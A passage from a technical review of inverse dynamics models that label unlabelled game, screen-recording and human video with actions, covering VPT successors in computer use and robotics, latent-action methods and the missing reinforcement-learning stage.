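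Some of these errors occur because different actions can look the same on video. Braking in mid-air changes nothing on the screen. When a car is stuck against a barrier, reversing to the right can look like driving forward to the left, because the camera moves too. Morin and colleagues had found that an IDM's advantage tends to shrink in games with momentum and gravity, and these cases show how that can happen.

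Pillai and colleagues also compared their IDM with a policy that plays Trackmania from past frames alone. The policy's F1 was about 0.9 for forward and 0.8 for steering, compared with 0.92 and 0.87 for the IDM. They suspect their IDM had partly learned what players usually do in a given spot instead of how each key changes the picture. Labels based on players' habits would add little, since a policy could guess them without the IDM.

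The NVIDIA team's experiments are a reason for caution about VPT more than evidence against it, because the team trained on about 25 minutes of Trackmania and an hour of Cyberpunk and ran each experiment once. VPT's IDM learned from far more play and had a much larger advantage over a policy that saw only past frames. But Baker and colleagues published only an overall accuracy for key presses. Progress in Minecraft depends on rare presses, such as the one that opens the inventory, and an IDM could miss all of them and lose almost no accuracy. VPT's IDM probably recognised the inventory key, because the inventory fills the screen when it opens, but the overall figure does not show how well it recognised other rare presses.

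### Using a computer

In some ways, screen recordings suit an IDM better than game footage does. If a "k" appears in a document, the user almost certainly pressed that key. But some actions have no immediate visible effect. Copying a sentence, for example, changes nothing on the screen until the user pastes it, perhaps a minute later.

The clearest published gain comes from *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), which used unlabelled video to train an agent for computer tasks. It trained an IDM to detect clicks, typing and scrolling, and ran it on 39,000 YouTube videos, which yielded 1.52 million steps. Further pretraining on these steps raised the agent's success on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software, from 9.3% to 15.8%. On AgentNetBench, which scores individual steps, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 69.3%. The labels had the weakness that Pillai and colleagues describe. The IDM's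 reported F1 was 0.78 over all actions and 0.86 for scrolling, but only 0.14 for pressing keys.

Other groups use tutorial videos as instructions. *Watch and Learn* (2025) trains an IDM on more than 600,000 labelled steps from real websites to infer the action between two consecutive screens. A search system then finds YouTube tutorials that fit a task and converts them into sequences of steps, which can be used as training data or as worked examples for the agent. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) searches for tutorials, filters them, and gives the useful ones to the agent while it works, without changing the agent's training. Methods like these need an agent that can already follow instructions, so they depend on language models from the start.

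FDM-1 is the closest copy of VPT. Standard Intelligence trained this policy from scratch, without a language model, on part of its huge collection of screen recordings, according to its *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*. The IDM labels the highest-confidence actions first, then uses them to infer the rest, which helps with cases like copying and pasting. The company thinks VPT's six seconds of context were too short for office work, so it built a video encoder that fits nearly two hours of 30-frame-per-second video into one million tokens.

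Standard Intelligence compared policies trained on IDM labels with policies trained on contractors' recorded actions, running 5,000 attempts per task for each. The IDM labels gave better results on tasks that depend on mouse control, such as hitting a target. On typing and verbal tasks, the policy with IDM labels improved more slowly, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. VideoAgentTrek has the same weakness. FDM-1 also learned to steer a car around a block in San Francisco with less than an hour of driving data. Before it had learned much, it chose correctly among "left", "right" and "no key" half the time, which beat a version without the video pretraining. The company ran all these tests itself and reports no score on a public benchmark, so we can't compare FDM-1 with other computer-using agents.

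p(doom) has also released an open IDM for Mac screen recordings, *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, but evaluated it on just 44 clips.

The leading agents seem to have taken a different route. Standard Intelligence, a competitor with an interest in drawing the contrast, describes the usual recipe as fine-tuning a vision-language model on screenshots that contractors have annotated, then using RL on particular tasks. Karpathy also told Patel that today's computer-using agents start from a large language model. Neither account rules out that the large laboratories also train on labelled screen recordings. Still, in computer use, where VPT's team had the highest hopes, the prior seems to come mainly from text and images, with video as a supplement at best.

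### Why a human video has no robot action

A video of a Minecraft player chopping a tree doesn't include the key presses, but the player did make them, and an agent could repeat them exactly. When a person pours coffee on video, there are no robot commands to recover, because no robot did it. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* that human and robot hands differ in shape and joints, so no exact conversion exists between them. Even a perfect copy of the hand's pose would leave out how firmly to grip. The images differ too, because the robot's camera will show a robot arm.

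Their solution, RoboTryOn, turns the person in the video into a robot before labelling anything:

1. The program picks frames in which the wrists slow down, and an image model replaces the human arms with the robot's.
2. A video model fills in the motion between these frames, guided by the movement of the person's hands.
3. An IDM, trained on recordings of people operating the robot by remote control, infers the robot's joint commands from the generated video.
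4. The program corrects the wrist positions, which the IDM estimates less accurately than the original hand tracking does.

The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained robot policy on the results. They tested two two-armed robots on seven tasks, such as pouring and brushing, with 50 human videos of each task and no robot demonstrations. When trained only on remote-controlled recordings of other tasks, the robots succeeded in 2.1% of attempts. With the converted videos, they succeeded in 60.0%. Two earlier methods, which map the human hand directly onto the robot's, succeeded in less than 10% of attempts.

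The action labels account for part of the difference. When the team replayed them in simulation, the task succeeded in 69.7% of 66 episodes with labels from the IDM and in 34.8% with directly mapped labels. The directly mapped labels did worse mostly because the mapped hands failed to get a secure grasp. Without the wrist correction, success on the seven tasks fell from 73.0% to 48.0% on one of the robots.

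RoboTryOn shows that an IDM can be useful even when the original video contains no suitable action. But its human videos were recorded for these particular tasks, whereas VPT used footage that strangers had already posted. On the four tasks that also had robot demonstrations, the videos made labour cheaper, achieving the same success rate for about a third of the recording cost.

*VeriTouch* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used no human video. A model takes a photograph and an instruction and generates video and touch signals for a robot doing the task. A second set of models rejects implausible results, such as those where the touch sensor registers contact before the gripper reaches the object. An IDM then labels what remains. Across four policies and five delicate tasks, such as picking up an egg, average success was 19.4% with real demonstrations alone. Adding generated demonstrations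 raised it to 22.9% without the filter and 33.8% with it. In another experiment with one policy, success rose from 33.0% to 67.0% as the filtered data grew to four times the amount of real data. The gains depended heavily on the quality of the video, because the IDM also labels impossible grasps.

Choi and colleagues pretrained a policy on a more distant source, people playing computer games, then fine-tuned it for robots. The table gives success rates in percent.

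| Test | No game pretraining | 259 hours of recorded play | Recorded play plus IDM-labelled YouTube video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated handling of objects) | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| Meta-World (simulated handling of objects) | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| Real arm putting a cube in a box | 70.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |

Recorded play with true labels seemed to help in three of the four tests, although the gain on the real arm was three more successes in 30 attempts. The IDM-labelled video, which provided four times as much data, clearly helped only in navigation and made results on LIBERO somewhat worse. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects needs precise labels, while navigation benefits from variety. In their abstract, they attribute the 96.6% and the 83.3% to a model trained on more than 1,300 hours, but the first figure comes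 from the model trained without YouTube video.

### Latent actions

An IDM like VPT's needs labelled recordings, and these exist only if everyone uses the same controls. A group of methods avoids both requirements by letting a model invent its own vocabulary of actions. To see why this is possible, it helps to look at how the models fit together. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a policy, an IDM and a model that predicts the next picture are all parts of one joint distribution over actions and what happens next. If h is everything the agent has seen and done, a its next action and o′ the next picture, then

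p(a, o′ | h) = π(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a) = p(o′ | h) · p(a | h, o′).

Summing the right-hand side over all possible next pictures gives the policy π(a | h). The first factor, p(o′ | h), is the probability of each next picture when people are in control, and unlabelled video is enough to learn it. The second factor is the IDM, which needs labels, but far fewer than training the policy directly would. VPT's split between unlabelled and labelled video therefore applies beyond Minecraft, wherever the people in the video and the agent choose from the same set of actions a.

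Latent-action methods replace a with a code z. An inverse model I looks at two consecutive pictures and produces a code, and a forward model F has to reconstruct the second picture from the first and the code. In its simplest form, training minimises

Σ ‖ o_(t+1) − F(o_t, z_t) ‖², where z_t = I(o_t, o_(t+1)).

The code has to be small, or the inverse model could pass the whole second picture through it. A small code keeps what the first picture doesn't reveal, which in a game is often what the player did. If a character can go left, go right or jump, three codes would be enough to tell the forward model which it did. A policy then learns to predict codes from past pictures, just as VPT's policy learned to predict key presses.

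Pillai and colleagues describe two examples. LAPO learned codes from 8 million frames of Procgen games without action labels. Genie, from Google DeepMind, scaled the idea up to 30,000 hours of video, and the part that learns the codes has 300 million parameters. Codes can also describe the movements of a human hand and a robot gripper in the same terms. Yue and colleagues note that most robotics papers that label video with an IDM now use such codes.

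But nobody knows in advance what a code means. Before the agent can press a button or move a motor, it needs further training on labelled examples to translate the codes into real actions. Pillai and colleagues add that the translated actions may reproduce the behaviour in the videos without matching the keys the player pressed. That is harmless if only the behaviour matters. But the codes capture whatever best predicts the next picture, which could include a moving camera or an enemy as well as the player's choices. They also miss key presses with no immediate visible effect, such as copying text. Yue and colleagues chose real key presses for simplicity and because the method scales, and left a direct comparison with latent actions to future work.

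### The missing reinforcement learning

The second half of VPT's recipe, fine-tuning with RL, has spread much less than the first. Yue, Choi, Magne and their colleagues trained their game policies by imitation, and the robotics teams did the same. Standard Intelligence's recipe ends with a policy that predicts the next action, as VPT's foundation model did before any fine-tuning. There is a recipe for computer use that ends in RL, but according to Standard Intelligence it starts with a vision-language model.

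One likely reason is that RL needs practice that is easy to repeat and an automatic reward, and Minecraft offers both. Magne and colleagues solved the practice half of the problem for other games with software that takes over a game's clock, so a program can step through almost any commercial title frame by frame. But people had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, which is far too slow for the millions of episodes RL might need. Yue and colleagues found that setting up automatic scoring takes a long time even for one game. Zhu notes that real-world robotics often lacks accurate simulators and practice that is easy to repeat and can be reset after a failure.

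Desktop software looks like the best place to test the method next. Standard Intelligence says it can run over a million test attempts an hour on 80,000 virtual computers, and can copy a saved starting state onto any of them. It uses this system for evaluation, but the system would also suit RL. Until someone tries this, we don't know whether a prior learned from IDM-labelled video can overcome the exploration problem outside Minecraft.

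### Evidence that would show the recipe is general

The most direct test would be a scaling curve for computer use, with policies pretrained on anywhere from no IDM-labelled video to a million hours or more. Researchers would use the same labelled recordings, amount of computing and model size throughout, whereas VPT's team varied the model size. They would then measure success on whole tasks in a public benchmark, using programs that do not appear in the labelled recordings. If success kept rising with the amount of video, the recipe would work outside games. VideoAgentTrek's improvement of 6.5 points is promising, but small compared with what would make an agent useful.

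Even if the curve rises, video might not be the best use of the money. To find out, researchers would need to compare the video-trained agent with one that starts from a language model and gets the same computing budget for RL and annotated screenshots. Video would be worth using if it helped with tasks that are hard to learn from text, such as dragging shapes in design software, or if it let a much smaller model do the same work. If the language-model agent did as well without any video, that would suggest VPT's approach is mainly useful for games.

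A third test would use a long desktop task to make a comparison that VPT's team never made in Minecraft. Two policies would train by RL with the same reward, one pretrained on IDM-labelled video and the other only on the contractors' recordings. If only the first reached the reward, internet video would have enabled RL to succeed at the task, as Baker and colleagues believed it did in Minecraft.

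Evidence that the method works in robotics needs to come from videos that people posted for their own reasons, with bad lighting and hands that leave the frame. RoboTryOn's 50 clean recordings per task don't test this. In VeriTouch, success doubled as the amount of data grew, but a model generated the videos. The strongest evidence would be a similar gain from adding internet videos of people cooking or repairing things, measured on tasks for which the robot had no demonstrations.
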